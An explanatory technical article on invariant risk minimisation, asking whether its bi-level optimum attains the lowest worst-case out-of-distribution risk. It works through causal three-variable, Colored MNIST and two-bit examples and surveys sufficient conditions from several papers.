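# Does the optimum of invariant risk minimisation have the lowest out-of-distribution risk?

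## What is invariant risk minimisation, and what would a guarantee for it say?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training predictors in machine learning. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) for a common situation in which the training data come from several differing sources, such as hospitals or countries, and the predictor must later work on data from sources that differ from these. IRM searches for a representation of the inputs on which the same prediction rule is the best available for every training source. The search is an optimisation problem, and its purpose is to find a predictor whose worst error over all sources, seen and unseen, is as small as possible. Because the problem includes only the sources with data, it is not obvious that solving it produces such a predictor. A guarantee for IRM would be a proof that the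 solution minimises the worst error over the unseen sources as well as the seen ones.

### Cows, camels and environments

Arjovsky and colleagues begin with a thought experiment in which someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels using labelled photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The trained network then fails on easy photographs of cows on sandy beaches. Training only minimises error on the training photographs, and the network can reduce that error by associating green landscapes with cows and beige ones with camels. Similarly, Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, note that networks trained on medical data from one hospital often do poorly at others because they have learned factors specific to the first hospital.

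The landscape is a spurious feature, meaning that its relation to the label can change from one place to another. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, because a cow has the same shape everywhere. In a single pooled data set, both features correlate with the label, and nothing in the data shows which one is unreliable. Separating the data by source does show this. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but varies in strength, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. It is common practice to shuffle data from different sources together, which discards this information. For example, the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set for image classifiers, came from different writers working under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so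 that the training and test parts would contain similar mixes of writers.

An environment, written $e$, is one joint distribution of an input $X^e$ and a target $Y^e$. The data of one hospital come from one environment. (Toyota and Fukumizu use the word "domain" for the same thing.) The training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ are those for which data exist, and they form part of a larger set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ of all environments under consideration. Given a loss function $\ell$, such as the squared difference between prediction and target, the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

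$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big].$$

The out-of-distribution risk, or worst-case risk, is the largest of these:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f).$$

The out-of-distribution risk depends heavily on what $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains. Arjovsky and colleagues define the set through a structural equation model, a list of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations to produce a new environment. It is valid if no variable ends up among its own causes, the mean of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same, and the variance of $Y$ given those causes stays within a finite range. Without the last condition, the noise in $Y$ could grow without limit, and every predictor would have the same infinite worst-case risk. Other papers define $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$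 differently, and a theorem about the out-of-distribution risk holds only for the set in its assumptions.

### The bi-level problem

Nobody can compute the out-of-distribution risk from training data, because the maximum runs over environments without data. IRM puts another problem in its place. It splits the predictor into two maps. A representation $\Phi$ sends each input to a point in a feature space $\mathcal{H}$, a space of some dimension $d_{\mathcal{H}}$, and a second map $w$ turns that point into a prediction, so that $f = w \circ \Phi$. For the photographs, $\Phi$ might discard the landscape and keep the outline of the animal, and $w$ would then assign labels to outlines. The problem that Arjovsky and colleagues pose is to minimise the summed training risk

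$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi)$$

over all pairs of maps $\Phi$ and $w$ that satisfy the constraint

$$R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{in every training environment } e.$$

The problem is bi-level because its constraint consists of further minimisation problems, one for each training environment. A pair $(\Phi, w)$ is admissible if, with $\Phi$ fixed, no other map $\bar w$ on top of $\Phi$ has lower risk than $w$ in any training environment. A solution is an admissible pair with the lowest summed training risk.

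The constraint and the objective are both necessary. Without the constraint, the method reduces to empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard procedure, which minimises the average loss on the pooled data and would use the landscape. Without the objective, a nearly useless representation that sends every input to the same point would satisfy the constraint whenever the average target is the same in every environment, because the best prediction from no information would then also be the same in every environment.

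A representation that satisfies the constraint is training-invariant, which is weaker than being invariant across all environments. If cows stood on grass in exactly 80% of the photographs from both countries, and everything else were equal, the constraint would give no reason to discard the grass. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors, and that the scientific question is then whether the chosen environments identify the invariant predictor.

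The bi-level problem is hard to solve numerically, so in practice people train a penalised, single-level approximation called IRMv1, whose solutions can differ from those of the original problem.

### The guarantee as an inclusion

Write $\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ for the set of training-invariant representations. In the form that Toyota and Fukumizu give it, the guarantee is

$$\arg\min_{\Phi \in \mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{tr}},\, w}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \ \subset\ \arg\min_{f}\ R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f).$$

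The left side is the set of solutions to the bi-level problem, each treated as a single function $w \circ \Phi$. The right side is the set of functions with the lowest out-of-distribution risk. The inclusion therefore means that every solution to the bi-level problem has the lowest possible worst-case risk. Toyota and Fukumizu proved it in 2023 under certain conditions.

The guarantee has to cover every solution of the bi-level problem, because several can have the same summed training risk and the training data give no reason to prefer one over another. A single solution that does not have the lowest worst-case risk would break the guarantee. The reverse inclusion need not hold, since functions that IRM would never return may do equally well in the worst case. Even if the guarantee holds, IRM's worst-case risk can be high, because the lowest achievable worst-case risk is itself high when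 the invariant features carry little information about the target.

The left side adds up risks over the training environments only, while the right side takes a maximum over environments that include some from which nobody has data. The minimisation on the right also runs over all functions of the input, whether or not they factor through an invariant representation. A proof has to account for all of these differences, so the claim needs assumptions about how the environments relate to each other.

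The claim also assumes unlimited data from each training environment and an exact solution. All its risks are expectations under the full distributions, and Toyota and Fukumizu explicitly set aside how well any algorithm solves the problem. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, also work with full distributions for most of their analysis, but they explain what happens with finite samples. Noise makes even a perfectly stable relation look slightly different in each environment, so a constraint that demands exact agreement will very likely leave no predictor at all. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, calls the practical problem "doubly underspecified" because a learner sees only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. The inclusion removes only the second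 limitation. It therefore tests the idea behind IRM separately from the noise and optimisation errors that may cause IRM to fail on real data, and if the inclusion fails, neither more data nor a better optimiser can repair it.

### Three variables: a cause, a target and an effect

The standard example comes from Arjovsky and colleagues and has three variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1),$$

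where $N(0, v)$ stands for a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $v$. So $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. In one training environment $\sigma^2$ is 10, in the other it is 20. The set of all environments contains every modification of the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$, and every noise variance of $Y$ up to some finite maximum $\sigma^2_{\max}$.

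A least-squares predictor here has the form $a_1 X_1 + a_2 X_2$, and the table gives the coefficients for the three possible regressions. The paper does not list the mean squared errors, but they follow from the same equations.

| Regression of Y on | $a_1$ and $a_2$ in general | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Errors at 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | $1$ and $0$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 10 and 20 |
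| $X_2$ only | $0$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$ | 0 and 0.952 | 0 and 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has coefficients that stay the same when the environment changes. Its training errors are ten to twenty times as large as those of the other two regressions, so no method that selects predictors by training error alone would choose it. Its errors are larger because the cause $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 10 or 20, while the effect $X_2$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 1.

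The general formula for the error makes this concrete. While the three equations hold, the mean squared error of $a_1 X_1 + a_2 X_2$ is

$$\sigma^2\big[(1 - a_1 - a_2)^2 + (1 - a_2)^2\big] + a_2^2.$$

ERM on equal parts of the two environments minimises this expression at the average variance, 15, which gives $a_1 = 1/16$ and $a_2 = 15/16$. Minimising the larger of the two training risks instead of their average does slightly worse. The error grows with $\sigma^2$, so the second environment always has the larger risk, and the minimiser is that environment's own regression, with a weight of 20/21 on $X_2$.

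Now take a new environment in which an intervention sets $X_2$ to a constant $c$. The effect no longer carries any information about $Y$, and the error becomes

$$(1 - a_1)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise in } Y) + a_2^2\, c^2.$$

Since $c$ can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case risk is infinite unless $a_2 = 0$. Arjovsky and colleagues mention $c = 10^6$, for which the ERM predictor above would have an error of roughly $8.8 \times 10^{11}$. With $a_2 = 0$, an intervention that sets $X_1$ to $c$ gives an error of $(1 - a_1)^2 c^2$ plus the noise variance. This error also has no upper limit unless $a_1 = 1$. The only predictor left is $X_1$, whose error in any environment is the noise variance of $Y$, which never exceeds $\sigma^2_{\max}$.

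The paper calls this the only predictor with finite out-of-distribution risk. That is true among predictors of the form $a_1 X_1 + a_2 X_2$, but not among all functions. For example, $X_1 + \sin(X_2)$ differs from $X_1$ by at most 1, so its worst-case risk is also finite. Its worst-case risk is higher than that of $X_1$ because, when an intervention fixes $X_2$ at $\pi/2$, the sine adds an error of 1 to every prediction.

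Does the bi-level problem find $X_1$? Among linear representations it does, and the calculation is short. If $a_1 X_1 + a_2 X_2$ is the best predictor available on some linear representation, then multiplying it by a constant cannot lower its risk. For the squared loss this requires

$$\sigma^2\,(a_1^2 + 2a_1a_2 + 2a_2^2 - a_1 - 2a_2) + a_2^2 = 0$$

in every training environment. The equation must hold for $\sigma^2 = 10$ and for $\sigma^2 = 20$. Subtracting one from the other shows that the bracket is zero, hence $a_2 = 0$, and then $a_1$ is either 0 or 1. Two predictors survive, the constant zero and $X_1$. Their summed training errors are 60 and 30, so the bi-level problem selects $X_1$. Two environments were enough to expose a feature that looked excellent in both.

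### Two bits: a digit and a colour

For classification, Arjovsky and colleagues built a test called Colored MNIST. They labelled images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% of the test images. A network trained with ERM classified 87.4% of the training images correctly but only 17.1% of the test images, far below chance.

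Kamath and colleagues reduced this test to two bits, so that every predictor can be written down. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The digit bit $X_1$ equals $-Y$ with probability $\alpha$ and $Y$ otherwise. The colour bit $X_2$ equals $-Y$ with probability $\beta$ and $Y$ otherwise, independently of whether the digit bit is wrong. All environments share $\alpha = 0.25$, while $\beta$ may take any value strictly between 0 and 1. In the two training environments $\beta$ is 0.1 and 0.2, so the colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both.

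With the squared loss, the best prediction for given bits is the mean of $Y$ given those bits. ERM computes this mean on the pooled data, where the colour is wrong 15% of the time. If both bits are $+1$, then either both are right, with probability proportional to $0.75 \times 0.85$, or both are wrong, with probability proportional to $0.25 \times 0.15$. The mean of $Y$ is then 0.889. If the digit bit is $+1$ and the colour bit is $-1$, the mean is $-0.308$, which has the same sign as the colour bit. The other two inputs give the same numbers with opposite signs.

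The bi-level problem can be solved exactly by checking each possible representation. There are only four different inputs, so a representation amounts to a way of grouping them, and it satisfies the constraint if the mean of $Y$ within each group does not change with $\beta$. Grouping by the digit bit satisfies the constraint, with means of 0.5 and $-0.5$. Grouping by the colour bit does not, since the means are $1 - 2\beta$ and $2\beta - 1$, and neither does keeping all four inputs separate. Kamath and colleagues find only two other groupings that satisfy it. One puts all four inputs together, and the other sorts them by whether the two bits agree, which carries no information about $Y$. Both lead to the prediction 0 for every input. The solution is therefore the predictor $0.5\,X_1$, which has a lower training risk than the constant 0.

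The losses below are half the mean squared error, as is conventional for this model. Kamath and colleagues report the predictors and the losses at $\beta = 0.9$. The ERM losses at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ come from the same formula.

| Predictor | Both bits $+1$ | Digit $+1$, colour $-1$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.1$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.2$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.889 | −0.308 | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
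| Exact IRM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At $\beta = 0.9$ the correlation between colour and label has reversed. The sign of the ERM prediction always follows the colour, so it is wrong 90% of the time. Its loss of 0.985 is nearly twice that of always predicting 0. The IRM predictor has the same loss in every environment because it does not use $X_2$ and the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ never changes.

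The ERM loss rises linearly with $\beta$ and stays below the invariant predictor's 0.375 until $\beta$ reaches about 0.30. ERM is therefore the better choice for anyone sure that the colour will remain about as reliable as it was in training. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the ERM loss approaches 1.087, which is the relevant figure if the aim is to minimise worst-case risk.

### Two definitions of invariance

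So far "invariant" has meant that one map $w$ is optimal in all environments. For the squared loss there is an equivalent condition that is easier to work with, and which may go by the name of mean invariance:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^{e} \mid \Phi(X^{e}) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for any two environments $e$ and $e'$ and every value $h$ that the representation takes in both. Arjovsky and colleagues state the equivalence for the squared and the cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities), and Kamath and colleagues write out a proof for the squared loss and for the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. With the squared loss, the best prediction at a given value $h$ is the mean of $Y$ at that value. If one $w$ is optimal in two environments that both contain $h$, then $w(h)$ equals the mean in each, so the means agree. Conversely,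 if the means agree wherever two environments overlap, one can define $w(h)$ as the mean in any environment that contains $h$, and this $w$ is optimal in all of them. With the logistic loss the best output is a fixed increasing function of the mean, so the same argument goes through. (If the representation separates the two classes perfectly, that output would have to be infinite and no minimiser exists. Kamath and colleagues then ask for a $w$ that comes arbitrarily close to optimal.)

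Because of the proviso about overlap, mean invariance can hold trivially. If every hospital prints its own logo in the corner of its X-ray images, a representation that keeps the whole image never takes the same value in two hospitals. Mean invariance then holds because there are no shared values to compare, however much the network depends on the logo.

Toyota and Fukumizu use a stronger condition. They call a representation invariant if the whole conditional distribution of the target is the same in all environments:

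$$P(Y^{e} \mid \Phi(X^{e})) = P(Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})).$$

This is distribution invariance, which implies mean invariance because equal distributions have equal means. The converse holds for binary labels. If $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and has conditional mean $m$, then $Y$ is $+1$ with probability $(1+m)/2$, so the mean determines the whole distribution. The two definitions are therefore equivalent in the two-bit model. They are also equivalent for several classes under the cross-entropy loss, where the best output is the full list of class probabilities. Lopez-Paz notes that with this loss and an unrestricted $w$, the constraint of IRM reduces to the label being independent of the environment given the representation.

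In regression the two definitions differ, as the three-variable example shows. Given $X_1$, the target has mean $X_1$ in both training environments, so the representation $X_1$ has mean invariance. But the variance of $Y$ around that mean is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so $X_1$ fails distribution invariance. Every other linear representation fails it too. The constant representation fails because the variance of $Y$ is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other. Most combinations of $X_1$ and $X_2$ fail because the conditional mean of $Y$ changes between environments. The exception is $2X_1 - X_2$, which is uncorrelated with $Y$ and fails because the variance changes. If the constraint requires distribution invariance, no linear representation is admissible, not even the sensible answer $X_1$. For linear representations the inclusion would then be true only because its left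 side is empty.

This was deliberate in the original proposal. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the example partly to show the limits of an older method, invariant causal prediction, which looks for variables whose regression errors have the same distribution in every environment. They reject that method here because the noise in $Y$ may change between environments. They allow such changes, arguing that noise levels vary in real problems and do not change the best prediction rule. If the goal is only to predict the mean of $Y$, greater scatter around the mean is no reason to discard a feature.

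A guarantee for one definition therefore need not hold for the other. Suppose that a theorem establishes the inclusion under distribution invariance. Mean invariance admits the same representations and possibly more. One of the additional representations may have a lower training risk but a higher worst-case risk. It would then be the solution of the bi-level problem, and the theorem would not apply. A theorem for mean invariance does not carry over to distribution invariance either, because the solution under mean invariance may violate the stricter constraint, as $X_1$ does in the example. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge in a footnote that the original paper used the definition based on optimal predictors, and that they use conditional distributions throughout. Their theorem has one version for the cross-entropy loss, where the two definitions agree, and one for the squared loss, where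 they do not.

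## If a predictor is invariant across all environments, is its worst-case risk the lowest possible?

A representation can be invariant across the training environments but not elsewhere. Suppose, however, that a predictor is invariant across every environment, including those without data. Arjovsky and colleagues write that "one can show" that a predictor is invariant across all environments if and only if it has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk, and if and only if it predicts from the direct causes of $Y$ alone. They give no proof. The statement is true for some sets of environments and false for others.

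### A set of environments for which the answer is yes

The simplest positive result comes from work that began before IRM. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, a paper that reached its journal version in 2018, split the inputs into two groups. The conditional distribution of $Y$ given the first group, $X_1$, is the same in every environment. Nothing restricts the second group, $X_2$. The fixed-conditional domain set contains every joint distribution that fits this description:

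$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}} = \big\{\text{all distributions of } (X_1, X_2, Y) \text{ with } P(Y \mid X_1) = P^I(Y \mid X_1)\big\},$$

where $P^I(Y \mid X_1)$ is one given conditional distribution. The set is very large. In one of its environments $X_2$ is a perfect copy of $Y$, in another it is the reverse of $Y$, and in a third it is unrelated noise. The distribution of $X_1$ can also change freely. The definition needs no causal graph and no linear equations. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues add a technical condition, that all the distributions have densities with respect to one common product measure. Toyota and Fukumizu drop this condition for the inputs, so their version also includes environments in which the inputs never vary.

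Training data can show whether $P(Y \mid X_1)$ agrees across the training environments, but not whether it will also agree in an unseen one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume that it will. They admit that this is a strong assumption, but doubt that anyone can prove anything nontrivial about unseen environments without one of this type.

For the squared loss, the conditional mean $m(x_1) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1 = x_1]$ has the lowest worst-case risk of all functions of $X_1$ and $X_2$. The 2018 version contains this result for linear predictors and, in an appendix, for continuous ones. Toyota and Fukumizu prove it for all measurable functions. They also prove a counterpart for the cross-entropy loss, in which the whole conditional distribution replaces the mean.

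The proof is short. Take any rival predictor $f$ and any environment $a$. Build a second environment $b$ by keeping the joint distribution of $X_1$ and $Y$ from $a$ and drawing $X_2$ independently of both. The conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ has not changed, so $b$ also belongs to the set. Now hold $X_2$ at some value $x_2$. The rival becomes a function of $X_1$ alone, and no function of $X_1$ alone has a lower mean squared error than $m$:

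$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[(Y - f(X_1, x_2))^2\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_a\big[(Y - m(X_1))^2\big] \quad \text{for every } x_2.$$

Averaging the left side over the values of $X_2$ gives the rival's risk in $b$, hence

$$R^b(f) \ \ge\ R^a(m).$$

So for every environment $a$, there is an environment in which the rival's risk is at least as high as $m$'s risk in $a$. The rival's worst-case risk therefore cannot be lower than $m$'s.

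The rival may still do much better than $m$ in $a$. If $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ there, a predictor that outputs $X_2$ makes no errors. Its worst-case risk doesn't reflect this, because the set also includes $b$.

The result also holds trivially if the variance of $Y$ given $X_1 = x_1$ grows without limit as $x_1$ grows. Every predictor then has infinite worst-case risk, so every function, including $m$, is a minimiser.

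### When no environment makes the spurious feature useless

The only thing the proof assumes about the set of environments is that it contains $b$. The two-bit model shows what happens when the set doesn't contain $b$. In this model, the digit bit $X_1$ is wrong with probability 0.25 and the colour bit $X_2$ is wrong with probability $\beta$. The invariant predictor $0.5\,X_1$ has a loss of 0.375 for every $\beta$. When $\beta = 0.5$, the colour is independent of the label and the digit, so this is the environment $b$ of the proof.

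Suppose that $\beta$ never exceeds 0.2 in any environment, seen or unseen. The predictor $0.6\,X_2$, which ignores the digit, has the loss

$$\tfrac12\big[1 + 0.6^2 - 2 \cdot 0.6\,(1 - 2\beta)\big],$$

which rises with $\beta$ and reaches 0.32 at $\beta = 0.2$. Its worst-case risk is therefore lower than the invariant predictor's 0.375. More generally, if $\beta$ can take values up to some limit $b$ of at most 0.5, the best predictor based on colour alone is $(1-2b)X_2$, with a worst loss of $2b(1-b)$. This is below 0.375 as long as $b$ is below 0.25, the error rate of the digit.

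A predictor that uses both bits does even better. The best one outputs the mean of $Y$ given both bits, as calculated in the environment with the largest $\beta$. Its loss also rises with $\beta$, so that environment is its worst case. The losses in the table follow from Kamath and colleagues' model, although they do not consider such limits on $\beta$.

| Largest $\beta$ in any environment | Best worst-case loss, colour alone | Best worst-case loss, both bits | Invariant predictor |
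|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.161 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.320 | 0.264 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.300 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 | 0.480 | 0.364 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The invariant predictor is optimal only if $\beta$ can reach 0.5. If $\beta$ can go no higher than 0.4, the invariant predictor is barely worse than the best predictor, but if the limit is 0.1, its loss is more than twice as high. Someone who knows that a spurious feature will always stay fairly reliable should therefore use that feature, even when the goal is to minimise worst-case risk.

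Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also studied average performance. In their model, an effect of $Y$ has the form $\gamma Y$ plus noise, and each environment draws its own coefficient $\gamma$ at random. If the coefficients average zero, regression on the pooled data has a higher expected error in a new environment than the invariant predictor. If their average is not zero, the invariant predictor is guaranteed to have the lower expected error only when the coefficients vary enough between environments. On a standard data set about schools, their method did no better than pooling, and they suspect that the schools did not differ enough for the method to help.

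### A weaker condition that is still sufficient

The independent environment $b$ is more than the argument needs. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, start from any feature $\Phi(X)$ with distribution invariance, which may be a nonlinear function of all the inputs. This matters for images, where no fixed subset of pixels is the cause of the label. They call their requirement the controllability condition. For every environment $e$ in the set, the set must contain a modified environment $\tilde e$ in which

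1. $\Phi(X)$ has the same distribution as in $e$, and
2. $Y$ is independent of the whole input $X$ once $\Phi(X)$ is known.

If an invariant feature satisfies this condition, the conditional mean of $Y$ given $\Phi(X)$ has the lowest worst-case risk for both squared loss and cross-entropy.

The proof again compares a rival predictor's risk in $\tilde e$ with the invariant predictor's risk in $e$. In $\tilde e$, any variation in the rival's predictions beyond what $\Phi(X)$ determines is noise unrelated to $Y$. When the loss is convex, averaging out this noise cannot increase the risk. The averaged predictor is a function of $\Phi(X)$, so its risk cannot be lower than that of the conditional mean. Since $\Phi(X)$ and $Y$ have the same joint distribution in $\tilde e$ as in $e$, the invariant predictor has the same risk in both. The modified environment must therefore preserve the distribution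 of $\Phi(X)$. Otherwise the invariant predictor's risk could be lower in $\tilde e$ than in $e$, and the comparison would fail.

Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass. The feature is the animal's appearance, which wind and lighting affect. A photographer could reproduce the same wind and light in a studio and put the dog in front of a green screen, so that the background gives no information about the species. If the set of environments includes such studios, the condition holds. If every animal is photographed in its natural habitat, the background may predict the species better than the animal's appearance does, and a predictor based on appearance is no longer optimal. The set can also be too large. If it includes complete darkness, where every picture is black, the relation between appearance and label breaks down and the feature is not invariant.

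Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that controllability is a strictly weaker condition than the one in the earlier proof. In that proof, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues make $X_2$ independent of both $X_1$ and $Y$ and keep its distribution unchanged. Under controllability, $X_2$ may still depend on $X_1$. For example, the studio backdrop could vary with the colour of the dog's coat, provided that it reveals nothing more about the species.

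Their abstract describes the conditions as necessary, but the theorem shows only that they are sufficient, and the two-bit model shows that they are not necessary. If the set consists of just two environments, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the colour is informative in both, though in opposite directions, so the digit bit does not satisfy the condition. But the loss of any fixed predictor is linear in $\beta$, so its average over these two environments equals its loss at $\beta = 0.5$, which is at least 0.375. Its worst loss is therefore also at least 0.375, and the invariant predictor is optimal.

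### Hidden causes and limited interventions

So far, some observed feature has had a stable relation to $Y$ in every environment. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, allow hidden variables $H$ that influence both the inputs and the target. They write

$$Y = f(X) + \xi,$$

where $f$ is the causal function and the noise $\xi$, which has mean zero, depends partly on $H$. Environments arise from interventions on the inputs, or on other observed variables that influence the inputs, and these leave $f$ and $\xi$ alone. The causal function thus has the same risk, $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$, in every environment. A rival $g$ has the risk

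$$R^i(g) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}(\xi) + 2\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\xi\,(f(X) - g(X))\big]$$

under intervention $i$. The last term can be negative. The inputs carry information about $H$, hence about $\xi$, and a rival can use that information to beat the causal function.

An intervention that makes $X$ independent of $H$ sets the last term to zero, so the rival's risk is at least $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$. Christiansen and colleagues call such an intervention confounding-removing, and prove that the causal function has the lowest worst-case risk if the set contains at least one. One is enough because the causal function has the same risk in every environment, and under this intervention every rival's risk is at least as high. Koyama and Yamaguchi need a modified counterpart of every environment because the risk of their invariant predictor can vary between environments.

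The three-variable example, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, fits this framework if the noise in $Y$ plays the part of $H$. The causal function is $X_1$. Setting $X_2$ to a constant is a confounding-removing intervention. Suppose instead that interventions can only add a constant between $-s$ and $s$ to $X_2$, and that the noise variance $\sigma^2$ stays at 10. A direct calculation shows that the best linear predictor gives $X_2$ the weight $10/(11+s^2)$ and $X_1$ the rest, with a worst-case mean squared error of

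$$\frac{10\,(1+s^2)}{11+s^2}.$$

For $s = 3$ the weights are equal and the error is 5, compared with 10 for the causal predictor. For $s = 10$ the error is 9.1. The causal predictor is never optimal for a finite $s$, but its disadvantage shrinks as the shifts grow. In the general linear case, Christiansen and colleagues prove that the causal function is the only optimal predictor if the interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction.

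They also limit how far an optimal predictor can be from the causal function. If $g$ has a worst-case risk no higher than that of $f$, the mean squared difference between their predictions is at most $4\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$ in every environment. Since $R^i(g) \le \mathrm{Var}(\xi)$, the first term of the decomposition is at most the absolute value of the last. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most $2\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}$ times the root-mean-square difference. The root-mean-square difference is therefore at most $2\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}$, and squaring gives the bound. In the example with $s = 3$, the largest mean squared difference is 5, well below the bound of 40.

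Using a predictor other than the causal one requires knowing the limits on the interventions. The predictor that is optimal for an assumed set of interventions has a worst-case risk no higher than the causal predictor's if the true interventions lie within that set, but it can do worse if they don't. For example, the predictor that is optimal for shifts of at most 3 has an error of 27.75 when the shift is 10, while the causal predictor has an error of 10. This is perhaps the best argument for the causal predictor when nobody knows how large the changes will be.

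### Two invariant predictors, and the wrong one wins

When several predictors are invariant, the solution to the bi-level problem is the one with the lowest summed training risk. In 2021, Kamath and colleagues constructed an example in which this is the wrong choice.

There are two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each with possible values $-1$, 0 and 1, and the label $Y$ is $-1$ or 1. The inputs are independent of each other. $X_1$ takes its three values with equal probability in every environment. The distribution of $X_2$ depends on a parameter $\theta$ between $-1/6$ and $1/3$. It is 0 with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$, and $-1$ or 1 with probability $1/3 - \theta$ each. The label has the conditional mean

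$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1, X_2] = 0.3\,(X_1 + X_2) + g_\theta(X_1, X_2),$$

where the correction $g_\theta$ is 0 when both inputs are 0, and otherwise

$$g_\theta(1,0) = g_\theta(0,1) = 2\theta\big(\tfrac13 - \theta\big), \qquad g_\theta(1,1) = -\tfrac23\theta - \theta^2, \qquad g_\theta(-1,1) = 3\theta^2.$$

Reversing the signs of both inputs reverses the sign of the correction, which gives the other four values.

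The correction $g_\theta$ makes the mean of $Y$ given both inputs change with $\theta$. Without it, that mean would be the same in every environment, and the best invariant predictor would use both inputs. But $g_\theta$ averages to zero given either input alone, so the mean of $Y$ given just one input is still the same in every environment. The result is two invariant predictors, $f_1 = 0.3\,x_1$ and $f_2 = 0.3\,x_2$.

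Half the mean squared error of $0.3\,x_j$ works out to $\tfrac12(1 - 0.09\,\mathbb{E}[X_j^2])$. The mean square of $X_1$ is always $2/3$, while that of $X_2$ is $2/3 - 2\theta$. So the losses are

$$R^\theta(f_1) = 0.47, \qquad R^\theta(f_2) = 0.47 + 0.09\,\theta.$$

If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, $f_2$ has the lower training risk in each of them, so the bi-level problem selects it. For example, the loss of $f_2$ is 0.461 at $\theta = -0.1$ and 0.4655 at $\theta = -0.05$. But $\theta$ can be positive in other environments. As it approaches $1/3$, the loss of $f_2$ approaches 0.5, no better than always predicting 0, whereas the worst-case risk of $f_1$ is 0.47. The relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ is the same in these environments, but $X_2$ is almost always 0 and rarely takes the values that are informative about $Y$.

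More training environments do not necessarily help. Kamath and colleagues prove that for almost every choice of two or more of these environments, the predictors invariant across them are exactly those invariant across the whole family, and that each uses at most one of the two inputs. Two environments are therefore almost always enough to identify the invariances. By the formula for the losses, the choice between $f_1$ and $f_2$ depends on the average of $\theta$ over the training environments, and the bi-level problem selects $f_2$ whenever this average is negative.

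The stricter definition of invariance does not help either, because the label is binary and so both predictors have distribution invariance as well as mean invariance. A still stronger condition would require the joint distribution of $Y$ and $\Phi(X)$ to be the same in every environment. The risk of an admissible predictor would then be constant across environments, and the solution would be $f_1$. Kamath and colleagues consider this condition too strict in general, since no representation can satisfy it if the overall frequency of the labels differs between environments.

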